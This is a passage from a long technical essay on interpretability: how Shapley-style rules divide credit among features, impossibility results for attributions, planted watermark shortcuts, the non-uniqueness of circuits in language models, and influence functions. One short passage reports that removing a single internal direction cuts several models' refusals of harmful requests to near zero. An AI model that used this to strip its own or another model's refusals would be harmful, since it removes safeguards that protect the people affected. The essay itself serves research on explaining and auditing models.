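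These corrected scores are useful for showing what guarantees an output, but they no longer measure how far each feature moved it. They also conflict with the joint baseline. For the model that returns x₁, the corrected scores are 1 and 0, while the joint baseline gives each feature 0.25. Further axioms can determine a worth function, but people then have to choose between sets of axioms, as they did with rules for dividing costs.

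### Choosing the rule of division

Other recent work treats the last step as open too. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the usual axioms govern only how an analyst summarises the table, and that no summary can rescue a badly chosen worth function. The one condition they keep is efficiency, and they describe two large families of rules that satisfy it:

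- The **Weber set** contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders, with any probabilities for the orders. The Shapley value makes all orders equally likely.
- The **Harsanyi set** contains every rule that splits each interaction among the features involved, in any non-negative proportions. The Shapley value splits each one equally.

With two features and a positive interaction, both families give the range found at the start, in which A gets between 20 and 50.

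Another rule sometimes has a clear advantage over the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a model that adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and ignores a third that is correlated with x₁. They divide up the variance of the output instead of a single prediction. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value credits the three features with 34%, 50% and 16%. A proportional rule gives 50%, 50% and 0%, which is better for detecting features that the model doesn't use. Someone looking for proxies might prefer the Shapley result.

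Kumar and colleagues question the Shapley value's equal splits. They consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is 0, so the whole prediction comes from the interaction of all the features, and each gets the same share. When the values are 10, 1 and 1, each feature gets a third of the prediction of 10, even though the first value is much further from its average.

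Speed can also be a reason to change the rule. *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution* (Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that need only a small part of the table. The equal-surplus rule gives each feature what it adds alone, then divides the remainder equally among the features. A reverse version gives each feature what the output loses when that feature is removed from the full set, then divides the difference equally.

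An earlier example shows how much these can differ. A and B each produced 2 alone, and C produced nothing. A and B together produced 38, A and C 40, B and C 10, and all three 60.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal surplus | 20.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Reverse equal surplus | 39.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Average of the two | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 15 | 15 |

With three features, the average of the two rules always equals the Shapley value, but with four or more it can differ. For 20 features, calculating the average requires 42 outcomes, while calculating the Shapley value requires more than a million. Hiraki and colleagues adjust the average so that a feature with no effect gets no credit, and report that the results stay close to exact SHAP on tabular data. They also prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, some of which limit how many outcomes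 the rule may use.

### Does a stated purpose settle the matter?

Defenders of these methods can reply that the choice of worth function is not arbitrary once the analyst says what the explanation is for. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes this view, holding that no way of filling in absent features is better in itself and that each suits certain tasks. For instance, averaging over matching cases suits explanations of a whole system in which impossible combinations would cause trouble, while causal calculations suit explanations of the process that generated the data. Kumar and colleagues, though much more critical of Shapley values, also want methods designed for specific uses.

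Sarpong and Commey also argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, including the choice of worth function and baseline. Such a report lets another analyst repeat the calculation and catch mistakes.

The purpose of an attribution often settles which table to use. Suppose x₂ in the copy example records an applicant's sex, and x₁ is another entry on the form that always matches it. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the entry for sex should change that entry alone. The output stays the same, so the model doesn't use it. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats men and women differently should compare real cases, and will find that the average output is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other.

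Neither auditor needs to divide credit into shares. The first can report the effect of changing one entry, and the second can report the difference between two averages. Anyone with the model and the data can check both findings. The second auditor gets a share of 0.25 for x₂ only if she goes on to split credit equally between two entries that always match, and her purpose gives her no reason to make the split equal.

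## Can feature credits predict what a model will do?

A share of credit would be easier to defend if it predicted something people could observe. Suppose an explanation credits a loan applicant's income with 10 points of her score. She might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, and anyone with access to the model could find out by raising the income entry and running the model again. If credits reliably predicted the result, Thomas's complaint that nobody can check them would be much weaker.

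Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at such predictions. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear:

- **Complete** means that the credits add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the reference cases. This is the efficiency axiom applied to a prediction.
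- **Linear** means that the credits for a sum of models are the sums of their credits. The important case is a model that adds up a separate function of each feature. Each feature's credit then comes from its own function alone.

### Same credit, different behaviour

To see how the proof works, suppose a model scores applicants by income band, the five bands are equally common, and our applicant is in band 3.

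| Model | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Credit for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 25 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 10 |
| Falling | 25 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Flat | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Rising, with different ends | 100 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 | −20 |

The first three models all give her a score of 50, and each has an average score of 40, so any complete method has to credit her income with 10. But moving up one band would raise her score by 10 under the first model, lower it by 10 under the second and leave it unchanged under the third. Integrated gradients with band 1 as the baseline can't distinguish the models either, since it credits her income with 50 − 25 = 25 in all three.

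The last model behaves exactly like the first in bands 2 to 4. Its credit is −20 only because the high scores in bands 1 and 5 raise the average to 70. An applicant who took the −20 to mean that her income was too high would be wrong, because dropping to band 2 would lower her score by 10 points.

Real models have more than one feature. If the lender adds a function of age and another of savings to any of these models, the credit for income stays the same because of linearity.

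The construction leaves the outputs near the applicant alone and adjusts the outputs further away until the credit has the desired value. It therefore works only if some reference cases lie outside her neighbourhood and the class of possible models includes ones that behave one way near her and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but straight-line models don't. If every extra income band changed the score by the same number of points, a positive credit for someone with an above-average income would show that the score rises with income.

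### Why no test beats guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user sees the credits and must choose between two claims about the model, such as "the score rises with income near this applicant" and "it falls". A test is any rule for making that choice from the credits, and the rule may be partly random.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the test is. Sensitivity is the test's lowest probability of giving the right verdict among all models where the score rises, and specificity is the corresponding minimum for models where it falls. Guessing "rises" with probability p, without looking at the credits, gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1.

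Now take any test that uses the credits. The rising and falling models in the table have the same credits, so the test must answer "rises" with the same probability, q, for both. It is then right about the rising model with probability q and right about the falling one with probability 1 − q. Since sensitivity and specificity are the lowest values over all models, they cannot exceed these two numbers, so

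sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Guessing already achieves this. Telling the user the model's prediction wouldn't help, because both models also give the applicant a score of 50.

The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to methods that aren't complete. The plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at the applicant's own position, is positive in the rising model and negative in the falling one. It doesn't measure how her score compares with the average, but she doesn't need that comparison to find out what a small change would do.

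### Recourse and spurious features

Such extreme pairs of models might be rare in practice, so *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also includes experiments on eight datasets. They cover two tasks:

- **Recourse:** would raising a feature somewhat give a higher output, on average, than lowering it? In the rising model above, the answer for income is yes.
- **Spurious features:** do small changes to a feature leave the output unchanged? In the flat model, they do.

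The researchers compared what users would infer from the credits with how the models behaved. They plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to the diagonal that random guessing produces. These were trained networks, so the problem is not limited to models built to make the methods fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to carry it out. For recourse, that means running the model on a range of higher and lower values and comparing the average outputs. In the example, two runs, on bands 2 and 4, are enough to distinguish the first three models.

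They proved that this approach can outperform complete and linear attributions, and gave a worked example, but their experiments did not measure the advantage. The approach can also take a lot of computation, since by their formula it needs about 22,000 evaluations of the model to reach a sensitivity of 90%. But the result is a removal effect, which another analyst can check.

### When credits do carry information

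The theorem concerns the worst case within a class of models, so it does not show that credits mislead users about most trained models. A test could give the right answer for 95% of the models that lenders use and still have a sensitivity of zero, because sensitivity depends on the worst model. Background knowledge can also rule out the troublesome cases. If a lender guarantees that its score never falls as income rises, the falling model is impossible, though the applicant then knows the direction without the credits.

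Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examined how much background knowledge a user needs. They start with all the models in some class that give the correct prediction for one case, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning it is worse at fitting random labels.

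By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores for a case depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep tree can fit any finite set of other points using regions small enough to exclude all those inputs. The SHAP scores therefore don't restrict the tree's outputs at these other points.

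SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth once the collection of points is large enough. Being informative is a fairly weak requirement, since an explanation can shrink the set of possible models without answering a particular user's question.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) offers a more favourable reply to Bilodeau and colleagues. It points out that the tests in the theorem vary one feature at a time, while the user gets SHAP scores for only one value of that feature. Scores for a range of values would answer the question. In the example, the credits for bands 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 10 and 20 in the rising model, and 20, 10 and 0 in the falling one. This is correct, but an analyst has to run the model on bands 2 and 4 to calculate those credits, and those two outputs already show whether the model rises or falls.

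Enouen and Liu think the real limitation of SHAP is interaction between features. They proved that SHAP scores over a range of values can answer every question about a class of models only if the features in those models don't interact. One of their datasets records hourly demand for rental bikes, which follows a different daily pattern at weekends. A model that adds up a separate effect for each feature left 17.4% of the variation in demand unexplained, compared with 6.59% for a neural network. Allowing the additive model 20 selected terms of up to three features each reduced its unexplained variation to 6.23%.

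They suggest using this comparison as a check. If an additive model can match the original model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions, users can generally trust SHAP on that dataset. Reproducing the predictions seems the safer criterion. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that different types of model can agree in their predictions and still have different SHAP attributions, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models use their inputs in the same way.

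Interactions between features can make even a whole plot of SHAP scores misleading. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP score for age is −0.22, and in a plot of many patients the scores rise with age, reaching about zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.

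In another plot, of one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP scores for age also seem to rise with age. Yet when the researchers increased only that patient's age in the model, the predicted risk fell. The plot leaves out the scores of the other features, which can also change with age. If the score for age rises by 0.1 while the score for chest pain during exercise falls by 0.3, the prediction falls by 0.2.

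Günther and colleagues propose adding a card that lists which conclusions an explanation supports. For each patient in the group, the provider varies the age and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes around the SHAP plot. The doctor can use the plot to predict roughly what the model would do if these changes are close together, but not if they are far apart. The card is an improvement, but its predictive value comes from running the model on altered inputs.

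### Can attributions reveal a planted fault?

Many users want a hint that the model has learned something it shouldn't have, rather than a prediction of its exact output. Feature credits could provide that hint even if they are a poor guide to recourse. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in the training data, such as a mark that appears mostly on pictures of one kind, and checking whether the credits reveal it.

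The early results were mixed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation, and found all three ineffective when the user didn't know what fault to look for, especially if the fault was hard to see, like a blurred background. Feature attributions could also suggest a fault in models that didn't have it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compared explanations of models with and without a planted fault, and gave more reason for optimism that some methods could detect an unknown one.

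For text, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial words that revealed the answer. How well attribution methods found these words varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the methods' settings.

In the best-known success story, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a model that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through a network one layer at a time. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was much more common in one of the two classes, and they concluded that the model was relying on it.

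In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled experiment that this story lacked. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points.

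The networks in the first group learned the shortcut. They ranked a random dog picture and a random cat picture correctly about 92% of the time when the test pictures had the same pattern of watermarks as in training. Their accuracy fell to 79% when watermarks were equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 89% on all three versions.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two forms of LRP. All five highlighted the watermark in every group. The watermarked area got roughly twice the average credit per pixel when the mark was there, and roughly average credit when it wasn't. If attributions reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should have got much more credit in the first group than in the others.

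| Comparison | Variation in the watermark's credit that it explains |
|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent in the test picture | 45–67% |
| Watermark informative or uninformative during training | 2–3% |

The watermark received more credit in networks trained without watermarks than in any of the others. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network.

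The researchers also reversed the coding of brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged, but SHAP and one form of LRP now assigned the watermarked area less credit with the watermark than without it. This may be partly because a baseline of zero means black under one coding and white under the other.

This is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove the network learned a shortcut. The watermark may still have affected the output, as the credits indicated. A network may have to process a watermark to recognize the animal behind it, and a network trained without watermarks may react to one unpredictably. The credits didn't show whether this effect was harmful, but testing the networks on pictures with a different pattern of watermarks clearly did.

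Other approaches may work better on planted faults. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link each prediction to specific regions of individual training images. They report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches, which conventional attributions had missed.

Tests without a planted fault have also given poor results. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 study of chest X-rays by Saporta and colleagues, in which all seven methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists. This result is harder to interpret because nobody had fixed in advance what the model should use. If the model relied on something other than the diseased area, a map that highlighted another area might be accurate.

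### How often do methods disagree?

If methods often disagree about the same prediction, a user who looks at only one may draw a conclusion that another would contradict. Krishna and colleagues measured how much methods disagree in a study first released in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that the study compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

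Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is often unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. In the flat model above, income correctly gets both a gradient of 0, because small changes in income have no effect, and a SHAP score of 10, because the applicant's score is 10 points above average. Sarpong and Commey advise users to check first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compare how the methods fill in absent features. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how analysts fill in absent features, and to how they treat interactions.

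A single method can also give different credits depending on how it is set up. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studied methods that alter parts of an image and record the effect on a model's output. Using models that detect floods in radar images, it examined how the choice of alteration changes the credits. It concludes that strong disagreement is a warning not to trust one explanation without further checks, but methods that agree can still all be wrong. In the watermark experiment, all five methods highlighted the mark, but a user who took this as proof of a learned shortcut would have been wrong about the networks trained on the balanced pictures.

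## Is there one circuit behind a behaviour?

In the watermark experiment, feature credits showed that part of a picture affected the output, but not what the network had learned to do with it. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit inside the network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes circuits as necessary and sufficient for a task, meaning that the model fails if researchers disable the circuit and still succeeds if they disable everything else. Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a behaviour, which suggests that there can be only one.

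### How researchers find a circuit

The most studied example is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, correctly continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this name task by hand. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe how such searches work:

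1. Choose a behaviour and a metric. For the name task, the metric is how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John".
2. Draw the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (units that process each word position separately), and each connection carries the output of one node to a later one.
3. Write a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs, such as one with three different names.
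4. Run the model on both prompts and save its activations, the numbers that its components produce.
5. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the corrupted run. This is called activation patching. If the metric hardly changes, discard the component.
6. Test the components that remain by replacing everything else. If the output stays close to the full model's, the circuit is faithful.

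Patching is one form of ablation. Researchers can also set an activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Or they can reverse the test, starting from the corrupted run and restoring original activations to see which ones bring the behaviour back.

A program called ACDC automates the search. It works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Discarded connections stay discarded, so earlier decisions affect the results of later tests.

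### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose a behaviour scores 60 in the full model and depends on just two components, A and B. Here are two ways they might work together:

| Components working | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 60 | 0 |
| B alone | 60 | 0 |
| A and B | 60 | 60 |

If either A or B is enough, they are duplicates like those described earlier, so a researcher who removes them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and warns that removal tests will systematically miss such causes.

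Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour. A program that tests components one at a time and discards those it doesn't need will keep only one of the two. If it tests A first, it discards A and then has to keep B, because nothing else can produce the behaviour. If it tests B first, it keeps A. The two resulting circuits are equally small and equally faithful.

The order of testing affects the circuit found in real models too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on the name task several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the attention heads within each layer. The heads' numbering is arbitrary, so no order is more correct than another. The circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

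Restoring activations in a corrupted run would find both A and B when either is enough, because each brings the score back to 60 by itself. It would find neither when both are needed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these cases OR gates and AND gates. They prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every member of each AND gate but only one member of each OR gate, no matter which. The reverse is true of the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour, so they recommend combining both kinds of test.

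In this example, the ambiguity disappears if a circuit must reproduce the behaviour on its own and removing it must also destroy the behaviour. Only the pair {A, B} then qualifies in either column.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Large models have too many possible circuits to test them all, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

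The researchers tested every circuit in this network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Different interpretations can describe different algorithms. For example, a network could compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

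The researchers found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps, even when they altered those steps. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

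As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one explanation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four operations.

The count of 85 probably overstates the variety, because Méloux and colleagues didn't require a perfect circuit to be minimal. Some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with a few unnecessary connections added. But extra connections can't explain why one circuit has hundreds of interpretations, and the researchers report that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

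These were toy networks, and language models might be different. To start testing larger networks, the researchers trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### How many neurons does an answer need?

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive testing to pre-trained language models by looking at only 12 neurons at a time. A demonstration by the company Goodfire prompted the study. A model that had to name the killer of the Lion King's father answered "Scar", but after Goodfire disabled 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", who is the Lion King. The demonstration did not show whether all 18 were necessary.

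Yavuz used three smaller models and up to 11 such two-step questions for each. For every question, Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations of the neurons in each subset with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely needed. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

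These alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence by how far the correct answer's score exceeded the first-step answer's score. When this lead was below 4, 13 of 15 cases had separate subsets that each worked, compared with 4 of 13 when it was 4 or more. This makes sense if the neurons' effects roughly add up, because a few neurons can then overturn a small lead, leaving enough others to do the same.

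However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the two groups contained different questions. The study also looked for alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons, so a confident answer could have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

### Two kinds of removal, two verdicts

Another of Yavuz's experiments used questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed the lead by at most about 1%.

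The neurons' activations were almost the same for every question. Setting them to zero removed a steady signal that the model relied on, but swapping them between questions preserved it. The group had passed the usual check, since zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, but Yavuz found no evidence that it held information about any particular question.

Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in a tiny model that a program had built to follow known rules. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same whatever the characters are. Setting this connection's signal to zero breaks the calculation, but replacing it with the signal from another input has no effect.

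An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit but searched for the circuit by swapping activations between inputs, so its three automated methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that matters under swapping and found that all three could recover it perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers say how they will ablate the rest of the model.

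The kind of replacement is one of six choices they identify. Researchers also decide:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- which word positions to include
- whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

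These choices can greatly change how good a circuit looks. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovered 87% of the full model's lead for the correct name. Ablating connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis, while ablating every word position gave lower scores.

The percentage a circuit recovers can even depend on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% if we average first. If we divide first, it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, for an average of 137.5%.

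Another choice is which connections to keep when testing a circuit. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for one set of circuits, depending on the model.

A faithfulness score can still be checked, because anyone who uses the same ablation, metric and prompts can repeat the measurement. Sometimes the question also determines the method. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the part of the model that makes it produce a name at all, and mean ablation if the aim is only to learn what makes it produce one name rather than another.

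### Can different circuits carry one mechanism?

Chen, Jin and colleagues found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model, and shared only 96. Each circuit got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. Removing either one from the full model reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

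They ran such a search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in every circuit. They concluded that mechanistic explanations of language models are inherently non-canonical, meaning that no explanation is the standard one.

That conclusion may understate the importance of what the circuits share. When the researchers reduced their circuits to a common core of 11 connections, that core alone got over 90% of the answers right. Circuits with a low percentage of overlap can therefore still share a small core that accounts for most of their performance.

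Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether different circuits compute different things. In their task, a model sees six words, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to repeat the sixth. They varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, and obtained 75 circuits.

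In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared only 38% of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits for different bands shared almost as many, 37% on average, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new examples rather than from specialisation.

To test what the differences did, the researchers then added connections found in only one condition's circuits to the core that all five conditions shared. The accuracy gain in the other conditions was 81–97% as large as in the condition the connections came from. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

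In another test, which didn't use the circuits, the researchers copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

A method that found no difference here might be unable to detect one. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules. A symbol at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. In these six, circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

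This is good evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. It covers only two fairly simple tasks and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also doesn't show whether the models contain several independent routes to the answer, or whether the searches all found one route and differed only in which dispensable parts they kept.

Different circuits sometimes implement different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on another. For the name task, all three models tested had pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, but arithmetic had no such pairs. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit on the other's inputs as well as compare the circuits' connections.

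### Finding a circuit and dividing its credit

Having several circuits for a behaviour is a different problem from having several ways to divide credit within one circuit. Either can occur without the other.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied five models that shared GPT-2 small's design and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They copied the outputs of attention heads from one name-task prompt into a run on another, and counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then gave the first prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. In each model, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient, and no single head was.

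By this standard, each model has only one smallest circuit, but this doesn't determine how much credit belongs to each head. In the earlier table, {A, B} is the only circuit when both components are needed, yet A's share could be anything from 0 to 60, depending on the order in which they are added.

The neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities show the opposite situation. When Yavuz set them to zero, their effects added up almost perfectly, so each neuron's share would be nearly the same under any rule that averages over orders. Yet each question had between 15 and 306 minimal subsets that produced at least half of the full effect. For example, if four neurons each lower a score by 10 and their effects add up, any of the six possible pairs produces half of the full effect, even though each neuron's share is clearly 10.

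Both problems can also occur together. From their common core of 11 connections, Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted a circuit with only three, which got 86.7% of the name task right by itself. They then removed these three connections from the full model in every combination:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

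Removing all three connections lowers accuracy by 68.8 percentage points, but the effects of removing each one alone add up to only 0.4 points. If an analyst adds the connections back one at a time, the second one added gets over 68 points of credit and the other two get less than half a point each. The Shapley value gives each connection about 23 points. Analysts can report these different shares while agreeing on the circuit and every number in the table.

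By contrast, an experiment can refute the claim that a particular circuit is sufficient. He and colleagues developed a statistical test for such claims and applied it to seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The test confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of attention heads, no larger than a stated size, was sufficient. These claims would still be true if many other sets were also sufficient.

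Showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient takes more evidence than showing that a circuit is sufficient, because researchers have to rule out every smaller set. Confirming a sufficient set took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, while ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000. He and colleagues tested 118 claims that no smaller circuit was sufficient and confirmed all of them. In one family of models, recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but exactly three in both a smaller and a larger one, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

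Even these exact numbers depend on the success threshold. When He and colleagues raised it from 90% to 95%, some of the five models with a single sufficient pair of heads needed three heads.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to the lack of a unique explanation. If an explanation is meant to predict or control a model's behaviour, it may not matter that other explanations would do so equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise describes this field's aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour.

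Méloux and colleagues give the example of a dispute over a method that finds and changes parts of a model's internal state. Makelov and colleagues objected that such a change could activate a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation would misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that researchers could still use the explanation to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides could be right, because they had different goals for an explanation.

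The pragmatic standard works well for some safety mechanisms. In each of five models that refused 65–91% of harmful requests, He and colleagues found a single direction in the internal state (a particular pattern of activations) whose removal reduced refusals to at most 1.4%. Someone worried about tampering can use this result without knowing whether removing another direction would have had the same effect.

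But an explanation can be adequate for one purpose and fail for another. When A and B are each enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only A reproduces it perfectly. An engineer trying to stop the behaviour, however, would need to know about both, because B would still produce it if she switched off only A.

A successful intervention may also work only on a narrow range of inputs. In Yavuz's two-step questions, replacing all 12 neurons selected for a question typically lowered the correct answer's lead by more than 150%, enough to reverse it. The neurons had similar effects when the same question was rephrased, but replacing them on other questions lowered the lead by only 9–18%.

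## Can a behaviour be traced to particular training data?

A circuit can show how a trained model produces an answer, but not what in the training data led the model to work that way. To find out, researchers ask how the model would behave if its developers had trained it without certain examples. Let D be the full dataset, R the examples to leave out, and v(S) the model's score for the behaviour after training on S. The removal effect of R is v(D) − v(D∖R). Anyone with the data, the training code and enough computing power can measure it.

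When R is a single example, this is leave-one-out retraining. Doing it for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so researchers have looked for estimates that require less computation.

### Influence functions, datamodels and Data Shapley

An **influence function** estimates the effect of leaving out an example without any retraining. It starts from the finished model and calculates how the weights would shift if the example counted slightly less. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give a formula for the resulting change in the loss, which measures the model's error on a test case:

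change in test loss ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The effect of leaving out a training example z can be estimated from the gradient ∇L(z), which measures how the loss on z changes with each weight. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ and dividing by N, the number of training examples, gives the estimated shift in the weights. The dot product of this shift with ∇L(test), the gradient of the test loss, gives the estimated change in the test loss.

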